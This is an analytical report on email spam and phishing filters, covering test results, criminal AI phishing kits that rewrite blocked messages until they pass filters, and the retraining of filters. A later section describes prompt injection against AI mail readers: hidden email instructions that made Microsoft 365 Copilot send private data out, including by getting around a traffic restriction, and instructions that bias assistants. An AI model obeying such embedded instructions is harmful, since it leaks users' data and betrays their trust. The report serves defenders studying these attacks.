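Virus Bulletin, which tests security products, runs a quarterly trial of email filters on live mail. Its spam comes from outside suppliers, and the largest is Project Honey Pot, which collects spam with trap addresses. All the filters receive each message at the same time. They can see the address of the server that originally sent it, so they can use its reputation as well as the wording. Virus Bulletin then calculates

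final score = catch rate − 5 × false positive rate

with newsletters counting for a fifth as much as other legitimate mail. For someone who receives equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, this makes a lost message five times as bad as a delivered spam, about half of Graham's ratio.

In the September 2026 *VBSpam email security comparative review*, by Răileanu and Luca, nine of the eleven publicly tested filters earned an award. Six got the higher award, which under the rules published in June requires a catch rate of at least 99.5 percent and no legitimate mail blocked apart from a few newsletters. The other three got the ordinary award, which requires a final score of at least 98. Bitdefender's filter missed 6 spam messages in 100,000 and had no false positives.

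The June 2026 review by Răileanu and Luca covers 16 days in May, with 97,781 spam messages, 1,177 ordinary legitimate messages and 53 newsletters. Nine filters earned an award that time too. The table shows the best and worst of those nine, along with the two that did not qualify.

| Filter | Spam caught | Phishing caught | Legitimate messages blocked, out of 1,177 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoSpamProxy | 99.988% | 99.99% | 0 |
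| Zoho Mail | 99.385% | 99.52% | 0 |
| Rspamd Premium | 92.960% | 94.14% | 2 |
| Rspamd, open-source version | 68.013% | 54.81% | 39 |

Small differences between catch rates near 100 percent matter at a large provider. If a provider received a billion spam messages a day, a filter with NoSpamProxy's catch rate would miss about 120,000 of them, and one with Zoho's would miss about 6 million.

None of the nine award winners blocked any of the 1,177 legitimate messages, but by the rule used earlier, their false positive rates could still be as high as 0.25 percent, or about one message in 390. Google reported a rate one fifth of that in 2015. The published range may also make the industry look better than it is, because half of the products in each round took part privately and Virus Bulletin did not publish their results.

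These catch rates put an upper bound on how much language models help bulk spammers. If half of the spam in the June test was machine-written, as in Barracuda's mail a year earlier, then Zoho caught at least 98.8 percent of the machine-written spam and NoSpamProxy at least 99.97 percent. These minimums assume that every message the filters missed was machine-written. They also assume that the two collections are similar, but the share of machine-written spam would have to be very different to change the conclusion. If it was only a tenth, Zoho would still have caught at least 94 percent of the machine-written messages.

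### Whether filters miss the same messages

Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) reports a separate test of add-on filters, which check mail that Microsoft 365 has already accepted. In August 2026 Microsoft 365 let through 131 of 93,734 spam messages and 4 of 9,725 phishing messages. Virus Bulletin warns against using these numbers to judge Microsoft's filter in general, because they depend on the test account's setup and the mix of mail.

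The add-on filters Coro and Elpha Secure caught 96 and 94 percent, respectively, of the spam that Microsoft 365 let through, and neither blocked any legitimate mail. Coro missed about 4 percent of that spam, roughly 50 times its miss rate of 0.075 percent on all spam in the June test. The two tests took place in different months and with different set-ups, but a gap this large suggests that filters tend to have trouble with the same messages. A provider that trained its filter on a second filter's verdicts would get useful corrections, though fewer than if the two filters made their mistakes independently.

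### The messages that were hard to stop

In both rounds, Răileanu and Luca described three messages that were difficult for filters. The messages used ordinary wording and were hard to detect because the sender looked trustworthy or the harmful part was somewhere else.

One of the June examples came from a real business account on Microsoft 365 that a criminal had probably taken over. It asked the recipient to process a purchase order. The message passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and Microsoft's filter rated it as unlikely to be spam. The suspicious link was in an attached Word document rather than in the body of the email. Another message was a genuine notification from the project-management service Jira. The attacker had put a false warning about a suspended web domain into a support ticket, and Jira emailed the warning to the victim from its own servers.

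The September examples relied more on disguising the destination. A German email about an overdue invoice linked to a page that checked the visitor's browser and redirected them based on the result, so a security company's crawler could easily see only the harmless version. An email to Romanian bank customers contained a web address written in an unusual format, which some filters may not have recognised as a link to a known server. The third, a Dutch warning about computer viruses, sent people through a chain of redirects whose final destination could change.

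These messages got past filters by using a trusted company's servers or by hiding the page from automated checks, not by being better written. A language model could have written any of them, but criminals don't need one to use either method.

### The 99.9 percent plateau

Filters had reached similar numbers two decades earlier. Yerazunis (2004), in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, observed that more than twenty filters based on word counts were available and that almost all had a claimed accuracy of about 99.9 percent. He doubted that better statistics alone would make them much more accurate.

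Yerazunis's own experiment used 4,147 public messages in ten random orders and counted the mistakes on the last 500 messages of each. An ordinary word-counting filter made 92 mistakes in 5,000 decisions (98.2 percent accuracy), and a filter that also gave extra weight to longer sequences of words made 56 (98.9 percent). Both results are well below the plateau, but he had chosen a difficult collection. When he classified these messages himself, he rarely reached 90 percent, compared with more than 99 percent on his own mail, so changing the mail affected accuracy far more than changing the filter.

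In June 2026, seven of the nine award-winning filters caught more than 99.9 percent of spam. This catch rate can't be compared directly with the 2004 accuracy figure, so it doesn't show that filters have passed the plateau. The 2004 figure counted both missed spam and false positives on one person's mail, with a filter trained for that person. The 2026 catch rate excludes false positives, and the mail came mostly from trap addresses. Accuracy would be a poor measure for the 2026 test because 98.8 percent of the spam and ordinary legitimate mail combined was spam, so a filter that blocked everything would have been 98.8 percent accurate.

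Yerazunis thought filters could pass the plateau by sharing information. If ten friends' filters all learned from the first friend to report a spam message, each person would see about a tenth as much spam. But people can't always report it quickly enough. On one small site, a spammer had sent mail to every account in less than ten seconds. Yerazunis therefore also proposed using trap addresses to identify the sending server, which cooperating sites could block immediately. Large providers and security companies now share reports and use trap addresses on a much larger scale.

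He also pointed out that a better filter doesn't necessarily mean less spam in the inbox. The number of messages that get through is

spam sent × (1 − catch rate)

so a filter that makes 40 percent fewer mistakes only keeps up with a 67 percent increase in spam. At the rate spam was growing in 2004, he expected that to take a few months.

### An old trick with new characters

Spammers have also kept using tricks that predate language models. Microsoft (2026) counted about 21,000 emails containing certain normally invisible characters on 8 February 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. Most came from a campaign offering loans to businesses, which put an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding". Readers saw the normal word, but a program searching for it would find two fragments. The trick can also work against text classifiers, because many of them split a message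 into familiar pieces of words before classifying it.

Spammers had used other invisible characters for years, but these had become well known in 2025 because security researchers used them to hide instructions to AI assistants. The campaign sent up to 2.37 million messages on a weekday and almost none at weekends. Its use of the characters fell gradually through March and dropped sharply after 15 May, but the campaign had begun before it used them and continued without them.

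The trick also made the messages easier to identify, because ordinary mail almost never contains these characters. Graham had found the same with misspelt words. Microsoft's first rule for detecting the characters mostly worked, but it also flagged legitimate messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters.

Microsoft reports that other parts of its filter flagged more than 99 percent of the messages without relying on the invisible characters. Those parts included sender and link reputation, authentication checks and machine-learning classifiers. This is good evidence that evading one check is not enough, although the figure comes from the company that sells the filter and does not separate the classifiers from the other checks. The remaining messages, up to 1 percent, could still number more than 20,000 on the busiest day.

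The spammers sent most of the campaign through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service whose servers had a good reputation. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that the invisible characters don't change the results of its checks, but it still relayed more than a million of these messages a day.

The service also routes links through its own addresses to record clicks, so the spammers may have had fairly good feedback. Yet they kept using the characters for three months while Microsoft flagged almost everything they sent. The trick may have worked better on other filters, or the spammers may have paid little attention to their results.

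The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) connects the messages to an operation that had sent thousands of AI-generated phishing emails through the same marketing service, as the security company Fortra described in 2025. The same operation therefore seems to have used both AI-generated text and invisible Unicode characters, a trick that any spammer could have used twenty years ago.

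### Why laboratory and product tests disagree

In the trials described earlier, rewording often got phishing past a classifier. *PiMRef* (2025) reports that spear-phishing emails written by a language model evaded almost all the detectors it tested. Yet commercial filters catch more than 99 percent of spam in Virus Bulletin's tests, at a time when language models probably write at least half of spam. Four differences could explain this gap, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

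The best-supported explanation is that commercial filters check more than the text, while many laboratory tests provide only the text. Teesside University, describing a trial with 63 emails, notes that AI-generated phishing often contains no suspicious links, which leaves even less to check. Microsoft's figures for the invisible-character campaign show that other checks worked when the spammer had tampered with the text. Virus Bulletin's examples also support this explanation, since the messages that filters had trouble with had trustworthy senders or well-hidden links. In *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025), Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, said that AI-generated spam was not a worry as long as it remained text-based.

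Sharing information between customers probably helps too, but its effect is harder to isolate. The paid version of Rspamd caught 93 percent of spam in June and the free version 68 percent. Better information about senders could explain some of that gap, but so could different rules or settings. Sharing may also become less useful. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) describes security teams facing thousands of indicators, such as the digital fingerprints of attached files, that never appear again. A block list can't catch something that attackers use only once. But attackers still reuse some things. About 92 percent of the invisible-character campaign's mail came from a single block of 256 network addresses.

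There is less evidence that retraining explains the difference. Yerazunis gives an example from December 2003, when spammers began copying a short copyrighted poem that a company had licensed to legitimate senders as a mark of good conduct. On one stream of mail, the poem went from a sign of legitimate mail to a strong sign of spam in less than a week. But a filter can learn about one poem much more easily than about messages that share no wording. Virus Bulletin's summary of the December 2025 review by Răileanu and Luca mentions an overall improvement in filtering, but the spam also changes between rounds. Between June and September 2026, the share of spam sent from American addresses rose from 41 to 68 percent. To measure the effect of retraining, a company would have to run last month's filter alongside the current one on the same mail, with the same block lists. In the 2007 TREC test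 described earlier, filters that stopped receiving labels got only slightly worse over three months.

The fourth difference is the mail used in the tests. Project Honey Pot, which collects spam through trap addresses, supplied 79 percent of the spam in Virus Bulletin's June test and about 71 percent in its August test of Microsoft add-ons. Trap addresses miss targeted fraud, so a filter that stops 99.99 percent of bulk spam but only half of targeted fraud would still score about 99.99 percent on trap mail.

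| Share of targeted fraud in the test | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.94% |
| 1% | 99.49% |
| 5% | 97.49% |

The filter would still get an excellent score on a test with little targeted fraud. Virus Bulletin's reviews give separate results for phishing links and malicious attachments, but not for messages that contain neither and ask for a reply. According to Help Net Security, such conversational attacks made up 18 percent of the malicious emails identified in 2025.

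This explanation fits the laboratory results well. Mail providers blocked none of Heiding and colleagues' machine-written emails, which a trap address would never have received. The composition of the test mail is documented, but no one has published a reliable estimate of how much targeted fraud filters catch. The losses from business email compromise show that some of it gets through.

Customers can also weaken a good filter by telling it to trust certain senders. A message covered by such an exception can reach the inbox even if the filter would have recognised it as phishing. Microsoft warns that phishing messages imitating familiar business services exposed the risks of such exceptions in the third quarter of 2026.

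## Reports on criminal tools and attacks on AI mail readers

Barracuda could see that spammers were rewording their messages, but not whether the results of one batch affected the next. Sellers of some criminal mailing kits advertise that the kits learn from earlier results, at least to improve delivery. Most of what investigators have published about the kits comes from those advertisements.

### What the kits automate

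Varonis' *SpamGPT* (2025), a report by security researcher Daniel Kelley, describes a $5,000 kit sold on underground forums that looks much like a commercial email marketing service. Its AI assistant writes phishing emails and suggests subject lines and targets. The rest of the kit manages the sending servers, schedules campaigns and counts how many messages arrive and how many people open them.

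SpamGPT can also send a test message to accounts the spammer controls, then log in to them and check whether it reached the inbox. If it went to the spam folder, the spammer, not the software, decides whether to edit the text or switch servers before starting the full campaign.

One of the seller's screenshots shows 20 sending accounts and 4 receiving accounts. Under the rule used earlier for detectors with no errors, the true delivery rate could be as low as 47 percent even if a test message reached all four inboxes. That rule assumes independent results, but accounts at the same provider largely share a filter, so one test may be enough to learn how that provider treats the wording. The test can't show how the provider will treat a million copies from the same server.

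Abnormal AI's *InboxPrime AI* (2025) describes a cheaper kit that the security company first observed in October 2025. The user picks a topic, length and tone from menus. The kit writes the email, varies it for each recipient and sends it through Gmail accounts under changing display names. Before sending, it checks the draft for features that often trigger filters and suggests corrections. Like the verdicts of SpearBot's critics, this feedback is a prediction and doesn't depend on what happens to any real message.

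*New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes TheMailer, a $6,000 phishing tool that runs on the buyer's own equipment and connects to six chatbots, including Claude and ChatGPT. It tests messages against spam filters and automatically rewrites the blocked ones until they get through. It also removes patterns typical of machine writing.

| Kit | Advertised price | Feedback used to revise the text | Who revises it |
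|---|---|---|---|
| SpamGPT | $5,000 | Inbox tests, deliveries and opens | The spammer, with the assistant's help |
| InboxPrime AI | $1,000 | A check for likely filter triggers | The kit suggests corrections |
| TheMailer | $6,000 | Verdicts of spam filters | The kit |

Neither Varonis nor Abnormal AI mentions using payment data to revise the text, and TheMailer's reported feedback loop ends at delivery. This is unsurprising because payments are so scarce. But a kit that keeps toning down a message until it passes a filter may produce one that persuades nobody. The spammer could still compare the income from two campaigns by hand.

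Automatic rewriting also works only against the part of a filter that reads the text. Suppose each rewrite has an independent 5 percent chance of passing a text classifier. The chance that at least one of *n* rewrites passes is

1 − 0.95^*n*

which is 51 percent after 14 rewrites and 95 percent after 59. At the 3 or 4 cents per email in the trials described earlier, 59 rewrites would cost about $2. However, a blocked test doesn't reveal whether the problem was the wording or something that rewriting can't fix, such as the sending server.

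### How much the advertisements prove

Several articles describe SpamGPT, but they are not independent. IRONSCALES, another email security company, credits Kelley for the information and screenshots in its article *SpamGPT*, and Information Age quotes him. Kelley worked from the seller's promotional material, and none of the three articles describes anyone running the kit.

IRONSCALES accepts that the SpamGPT kit exists and has the advertised features, but doesn't accept the seller's guarantee that every message will reach the inbox. It also noted that no research team had publicly tied a real campaign to SpamGPT. This is only weak evidence that nobody was using it, since an email may not show which kit was used to write it.

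The same article is less careful about what the kit could do. It describes attackers testing ten subject lines and sending the best one to everyone, and says successful templates are scaled up automatically. SpamGPT's statistics might make such a test possible, but Varonis does not describe the kit selecting the best subject line. IRONSCALES and Abnormal AI both sell products meant to stop these attacks, so they have a commercial reason to make the kits sound formidable.

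InboxPrime AI's online community has roughly 1,300 members, which Abnormal AI takes as evidence of an active user base rather than hype or a scam. But members aren't necessarily buyers, and some may be researchers or competitors. The developer had stopped renting out the kit and started selling its source code for a single payment. Abnormal AI suggests he had enough customers or wanted to cash out while demand was high. Weak demand for subscriptions would explain the change equally well.

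Prices are a poor guide to demand too. Rapid7, a security company that studied the underground market for AI tools, calls them volatile and says that fraud, rebranding and police takedowns affect them. Still, SpamGPT's $5,000 price gives some idea of who might buy it, because it makes much more sense for phishing than for selling pills. At Storm's rates, a spammer would need about 51 pharmacy sales, from 640 million messages, to take in that much. At the average gain of $136 per victim that Heiding and colleagues used, 37 successful phishing attacks would be enough.

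The number of kits on sale is a bad measure of how much criminals use AI, because many criminals may not need a special kit. Rapid7 found that criminals at the cheaper end of the market often default to free tools and stolen access to ordinary AI services. Language models already wrote at least half of the spam in Barracuda's data in April 2025, five months before Varonis described SpamGPT.

The companies behind commercial chatbots can also see the requests a kit sends them, so they could refuse those requests or close the accounts, which couldn't happen to a kit with its own model. Connecting to six services makes each one easier to replace, and a buyer with stolen accounts could switch between those as well. Closing accounts would therefore probably be less disruptive than closing a spam store's merchant account was in 2012.

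### Evidence from incidents and a lawsuit

Investigations of attacks are better evidence than advertisements for criminal tools, but they rarely show how the attackers wrote their messages. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) describes a report by the security company Huntress on device-code phishing, in which victims enter a code that gives the attacker's device access to their account. Huntress saw nearly 15 times as many of these attacks in the first four months of 2026 as in the second half of 2025. It linked much of the activity to subscription services that supply criminals with phishing pages and AI tools.

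Across hundreds of incidents, Huntress found no two identical messages, which suggested that the attackers were using generative AI. A simple template could produce the same result. With 15 gaps and three interchangeable phrases for each, it has

3^15 = about 14.3 million versions

If 300 messages each used a random version of the template, there would be a 99.7 percent chance that no two were the same. InboxPrime AI offers templates like this alongside its language model, so messages with no shared sentence structure would be stronger evidence of AI than messages that merely weren't identical.

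Google's lawsuit of June 2026 concerns text messages rather than email. According to Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026), Google alleges that a suspected Chinese operation called the Outsider Enterprise sent 2.5 million messages to Android users in two weeks in May. The messages allegedly imitated Google and other well-known brands, warned about compromised accounts or parcel deliveries, and linked to sites that asked for confidential information.

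The complaint specifically alleges that members encouraged one another to use Gemini, Google's chatbot, to write code for the fraudulent websites, whereas the headline suggests that Gemini helped write the messages. The reported allegations don't include software that revised messages based on clicks or payments, and the complaint didn't estimate the money lost. These are one party's claims in a lawsuit, though Google was in a good position to see some of the activity.

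Google also linked the group to 9,000 fake websites and more than a million fraudulent web addresses, or over 110 addresses per site if they all led to those sites. A filter that blocked each address would have far more to learn than one that recognised the sites. Google worked with AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon to block the texts, which didn't require knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

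### Machine-written code as a clue

AI can also leave traces that help a defender. Microsoft (2025) describes a phishing campaign from 18 August 2025 that used a small business's hijacked email account to send what looked like a shared PDF. The attachment was an image file containing a program that sent the reader to a phishing site. The attackers had disguised the program as data for an invisible business chart.

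Microsoft suspected that the attackers had used AI and used its own AI tool, Security Copilot, to assess the code. The tool rated the code as very likely written by a language model. The reasons included long descriptive names with random endings, an unnecessarily elaborate structure and generic comments in formal business language. But a person could have written code like this, and Microsoft did not report how often Security Copilot is wrong about such files.

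Microsoft's filter blocked the campaign using evidence other than the code's style, including the misleading file name, the unusual way the message hid its recipients, and a destination that Microsoft had already linked to phishing. The presence of disguised code also counted against the file, whether or not AI had written it. Microsoft says only that the traces AI leaves *can* become new signals for detection.

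Those signals would be weaker where legitimate developers use the same models. Suppose 60 percent of malicious attachments containing code look machine-written, and so do 30 percent of legitimate ones. Detecting that style then only doubles the odds that a file is malicious, compared with the twentyfold increase from the word "prize" in the first example. Attackers can also try to remove the traces, as TheMailer reportedly does for text, but rewriting the code that leads to a known phishing site doesn't make the site look new.

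### Instructions for the model that reads the mail

Attackers can also use prompt injection, described earlier, against a language model that reads mail. The model receives its operator's instructions and the email together as text, so it may follow a command in the email as if it came from the operator. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that Microsoft's search system indexes hidden text in emails and attachments, which makes that text available to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, when someone asks a question.

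Researchers at Cato AI Labs showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private data to an attacker's server, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The recipient doesn't have to open the email. Copilot retrieves it later, while looking for information to answer an ordinary request, and follows the instructions. Cato found three routes for the data: an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. The code route got around a documented restriction on outgoing traffic.

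The image route resembles the web bug that Graham-Cumming used to learn which messages had arrived, except that it can also send back the contents of the victim's files. It would give the attacker unusually good feedback, because receiving stolen data directly confirms that the instructions worked.

Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and Cato knew of no criminal use of them. Successful attacks like these also seem to have been rare earlier in the year. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), published in May, reports only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. The true number could be higher, because victims may not notice an attack that requires no click.

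### Counting and blocking hidden instructions

Microsoft has also tried to stop these emails before an assistant can read them. In a July 2026 notice, it announced a check that classifies emails containing prompt injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them. The check is on by default for organisations with either of two higher-priced plans. Microsoft later postponed its general release from September to October.

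Touil (2026) reports in *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks* that Microsoft caught almost 10,000 attempts in four weeks, or about 360 a day. The figure doesn't measure how many assistants obeyed the emails. It also excludes any emails the check missed, and many of those it caught could be copies of the same few.

It is also hard to tell how many of the detections were mistakes without knowing how much mail Microsoft checked. If the check covered a billion messages a day, or 28 billion over the four weeks, a false positive rate of one in 2.8 million would produce 10,000 detections even if there were no attacks. The check could wrongly flag a newsletter that quotes an example of prompt injection, for instance.

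Such a count can easily include emails that aren't prompt injection. Microsoft discovered the invisible-character campaign described in the previous section during an earlier search for emails that used the same characters to hide instructions from human readers. If it had counted every match as prompt injection, its total for 9 February alone would have been about 3,600 times the daily average in its November figure.

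Some attempts to influence AI assistants are closer to advertising than to theft. Microsoft reviewed links seen in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts to bias assistants for promotional purposes. In one demonstration, a button for summarising a page also passed an instruction to the assistant, which then stored the website as a trusted source for future recommendations. Like ordinary spam, this is unrequested promotion, but people encounter it later as advice from their own assistant.

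### When the filter is the target

Cato's attacks and Microsoft's new check both concern assistants, but a language model that sorts mail could face the same problem. A message might contain a hidden instruction to classify it as legitimate. The immediate harm would be smaller, because a filter that can only return a verdict can't leak anyone's files. But if the provider used the filter's verdicts as training labels, one successful instruction could mislabel a whole campaign, like the disguised spam in the self-training example.

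User reports might not correct these labels. People can see and report a suspicious invoice, but an email with hidden instructions may look like an ordinary newsletter. If their assistant later leaks a file, they have no obvious reason to connect the leak with that email.

A provider could give the model only the text a person would see. This would remove hidden instructions but also discard useful evidence, since hidden text may itself be suspicious. A separate program could check for hidden text without using a language model, although legitimate marketing emails often hide a line of preview text too. Hidden instructions don't work on the older classifiers, which only count words.

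## How mail providers retrain filters and what people still review

At first, Microsoft trained its spam filter on a small set of mail that twenty users had collected and labelled, then left the filter unchanged for many months. Words such as "free" and "money" remained good clues because few spammers had a reason to avoid them. Once filters became common, spammers worked out which words to avoid and which to add, so the old labels became less useful. By 2007 Microsoft was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day at Hotmail, its webmail service, to label one message each. It could train a new filter from scratch on more than a million messages in about an hour.

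Microsoft had to retrain its filters quickly because spammers adapted to them. Some techniques that did well on stored mail lost their effect within a week of going live at Hotmail. The filters in the 2007 TREC test got only slightly worse during three months without labels, but nobody had written the spam in that test to evade them.

### How Hotmail chose the messages

Volunteers' labels correct one-sided feedback only if they cover mail the filter blocked as well as mail it delivered. Hotmail's labels covered both. Each day, Hotmail picked one message at random from each volunteer's whole mail stream and asked the volunteer to classify it (Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite, *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale*). The message could be headed for the inbox, the junk folder or deletion (Chang, Yih and McCann, 2008, *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*).

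The only mail left out of the draw was the significant fraction that Hotmail deleted immediately, for example because it came from a server on a block list. If a block list wrongly included a small company's server, no volunteer would have received a copy of the company's mail, so no vote could have revealed the mistake. The scheme therefore corrected one-sided feedback for the text classifier but not for the block lists.

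The draw also gave too little weight to people who received a lot of mail, because nobody got more than one request a day. Suppose one person receives 100 messages, 90 of them spam, and another receives 10, one of them spam. Spam makes up 83 percent of their combined mail, but drawing one message from each gives an average of 50 percent. Hotmail could have corrected this by weighting each vote by the amount of mail the voter received. Chang and colleagues say the sample reasonably approximated users' mail, but they rely on internal studies that outsiders can't check.

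Many of the people Hotmail asked apparently didn't answer. It polled more than 200,000 volunteers a day in 2007, but Chang and colleagues' collection for April and May contains 2.67 million labelled messages, about 44,000 a day. If those were all the votes, only about one request in five got a reply.

A random sample is still better than relying on complaints. Hulten and colleagues had anecdotal evidence that people were more likely to report spam the more offensive they found it. Complaints would then include too few examples of polite spam, such as most fraudulent invoices.

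### Dishonest and divided votes

Spammers can also give a filter feedback, by marking their own messages as not spam. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) describes a dispute over a bulk email campaign. An associate of the accused said the messages weren't spam, because many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. Microsoft alleged that the accused had created those users' accounts for this purpose.

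The polling scheme was harder to abuse. Hotmail chose whom to invite and required accounts to be at least six months old, according to ClickZ's *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules*. Microsoft's patent filing, *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, explains that without a limit on polling requests, a spammer could open an account, send it millions of spam messages and vote that all of them were legitimate.

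The filing also proposes two ways to find unreliable voters. Microsoft could ask people about messages whose correct label it already knows, or train a filter without one person's votes and see how often the filter agrees with that person. The second method could wrongly exclude someone who recognises a new kind of fraud before other voters do.

Honest volunteers also disagreed about what was spam. Chang and colleagues grouped near-identical messages into campaigns and compared the votes. Only a third of the messages in these campaigns belonged to campaigns on which all voters agreed, and a quarter belonged to campaigns that between 20 and 80 percent of voters called spam. They calculated that even the best filter that gives everyone the same verdict would contradict 1.54 percent of all votes, though their other figures give a slightly higher rate.

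If people still disagree that much about which mail is spam, no single filter could catch 99.9 percent of what recipients call spam while blocking only 0.05 percent of the mail they want. A provider that reports such figures must be either adjusting its filter to each person or counting errors by something other than recipients' votes.

Chang and colleagues proposed a cheap adjustment, which was to give each person a separate threshold. It depends on the estimated share of spam in that person's mail:

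share = (messages the person called spam + *k* × overall share) / (all messages the person labelled + *k*)

The constant *k* keeps the estimate close to the overall share until the person has cast enough votes. If the overall share is 58 percent and *k* is 10, someone who has voted on two messages and called both spam gets an estimate of 65 percent rather than 100. A higher estimate lowers the threshold, so the filter blocks more of that person's mail. At low false positive rates, adjusting the threshold this way caught up to 40 percent more of the spam in disputed campaigns.

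### From votes to a new filter

Outlook.com, Hotmail's successor, continued the scheme as the Spam Fighters program. Word to the Wise's *Engagement filters for B2B mail* (2017) quotes Microsoft's Terry Zink explaining that the filter learned from the votes, not only about text but also about senders, authentication and attachments. Microsoft updated the filter several times a day.

According to WinCert's *Outlook.com and Office 365 Spam Fighters program*, Microsoft also checks the filter's accuracy by comparing each vote with the verdict the filter gave when it scanned the message, which reveals false positives as well as missed spam. This is a fair test even if Microsoft later trains the filter on the same vote, because the verdict came first.

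Microsoft's *Fighting Junk Email* still lists these volunteers as a source of training data, along with known threats and other users' reports. It also says Outlook.com's defences stop nearly 4.5 billion messages a day. If volunteers labelled 44,000 out of 4.5 billion messages, chosen at random, they would label about ten from a campaign of a million messages and almost certainly none from a fraud sent to 100 people.

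### Gmail's language model

*Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reports that Gmail's new language model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, "blocks 20% more spam than before" and reviews 1,000 times as much user-reported spam each day. ZDNET's *Google unveils new Gemini-powered security updates to Chronicle and Workspace* had already reported both figures in spring 2024, when Google announced the model.

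Wen doesn't say what either figure is measured against. Google already claimed that Gmail blocked more than 99.9 percent of spam, so unless the amount of spam grew, the model can't have increased the total blocked by 20 percent. It may have stopped 20 percent of the spam that used to get through, which would cut a miss rate of 0.1 percent to 0.08 percent. Or one part of the filter may have blocked 20 percent more spam, including messages that other parts would have stopped anyway.

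The figure for reports is more informative, because Gmail can't review more than all of its reports. If the number of reports stayed about the same, Gmail had previously reviewed at most one in 1,000. It may still have used the unreviewed reports as labels. Wen doesn't say how often the model misclassifies a report, or whether Gmail trains its filter on the model's classifications.

Users reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier, although email traffic had surged. This could mean that fewer scams reached them, or that they recognised fewer of the ones that did. Google also added a second model, which Wen compares to a supervisor. When Gmail flags a risky message, this model evaluates hundreds of signals and chooses the protection to apply, so it could correct a false alarm but not catch a message that Gmail hadn't flagged.

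Gmail blocks more than 100 million phishing attempts a day, according to *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026), an interview with Laurie Richardson, who leads Google's Trust & Safety group. Richardson called the work "a game of volume". Part of that work is finding signals that one Google product can pass to another, which would help Gmail recognise someone already caught elsewhere.

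Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* puts all blocked spam at nearly 10 million messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If that is more than 99.9 percent of all spam, at most about 14 million messages get through a day, or roughly one every six months for each of the 2.5 billion users Gmail had in 2024. Outsiders can compare this rate with their own inboxes but not with Google's records.

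The 99.9 percent figure also can't show whether Gmail's filter is improving. Google used it in 2019, when it said new models were blocking about 100 million more spam messages a day, and still uses it. "More than 99.9 percent" could describe a filter that misses almost one spam message in 1,000 or one that misses one in a million.

### Microsoft's automated triage

A company's security analysts have to check the emails that employees report as suspicious. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025) gives Microsoft's estimates that 90 percent of emails reported as phishing are harmless and that an analyst may need up to 30 minutes to establish that one is. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, a program built on a language model, checks the reported emails first. According to Microsoft's documentation, it closes the reports it classifies as harmless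 and leaves the others open for an analyst.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes Microsoft's own trial with 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Each analyst judged 25 of 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and another worked without the agent. A third group received the emails in the agent's order of priority but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

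The agent judged all 93 emails correctly, but only 11 were malicious. On large random samples, Microsoft measured precision and catch rate at about 80 percent each. An agent with that catch rate would still have a 9 percent chance of catching all 11.

To study the effect of the agent's mistakes, Bono reversed its verdict on some emails and gave a plausible reason for each wrong verdict. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious. The table shows how often analysts gave the wrong answer.

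| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong answers from analysts who saw the verdict | Wrong answers from analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

The agent's correct verdicts helped analysts, especially with harmless emails. But when the agent had wrongly marked a malicious email as harmless, analysts who saw the verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss it. The trial's scoring may partly explain the high error rates on harmless emails. Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one, so answering "malicious" earned more points on average whenever the chance that an email was malicious was above 20 percent.

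Bono concludes that analysts should skip the emails that the agent judges harmless, because they would mostly agree with it. Skipping them let analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if the agent made no mistakes, and 5 times as many if its precision and catch rate were both 80 percent. With the less accurate agent, the gain fell from 5 times to 3 times if 20 percent of the reports were malicious instead of about 12 percent.

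The same results also give a reason to review some of the closed reports. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, 120 of them malicious, and the agent's precision and catch rate are both 80 percent. The agent leaves 120 reports open, 96 of them malicious, and closes 880, of which 24 are malicious. Analysts who read all the closed reports and saw the agent's verdicts would find about 13 of those 24. With the verdicts hidden, they would find about 20 but raise about 300 false alarms instead of 120. A company could instead have analysts check a random sample of closed reports with the verdicts hidden to estimate how much phishing the agent misses.

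Closing reports unread also limits what the agent can learn. Analysts can correct a verdict in ordinary language, and the agent can store the correction as a lesson for similar emails. But analysts mostly see emails that the agent flagged as malicious, so they will mostly correct false alarms, and these lessons could gradually make the agent too lenient. This is the reverse of the one-sided feedback that an inbox filter gets.

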